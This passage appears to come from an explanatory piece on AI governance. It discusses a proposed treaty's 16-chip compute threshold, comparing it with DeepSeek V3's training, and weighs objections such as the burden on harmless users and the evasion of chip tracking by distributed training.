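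The access effect is a reason for setting a limit as low as 16 chips, far below V3's 2,048. At the same speed per chip, 16 H800s would have taken 20 years to train V3, even if the model had fitted in their memory. With the methods expected by December 2026, reaching V3's level would take the equivalent of about two and a half years on those chips. MIRI's draft also restricts research into more efficient training, because otherwise even this limit would soon allow models that the treaty is meant to prevent.

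The practical objection to a treaty threshold as low as 16 H100s is that it would cover thousands of harmless users. Two ordinary servers hold that many chips, draw about 16 kilowatts and fit in a cupboard, and many universities and small companies own more. The treaty would also rely almost entirely on tracking chips. A developer could try to evade it by spreading a large training run over many unregistered pairs of servers. This would be difficult with V3's design, because its GPUs spent about as long communicating as computing even over fast InfiniBand links. Other designs need less communication, so a treaty might have to count all the chips one organisation controls, wherever they are.
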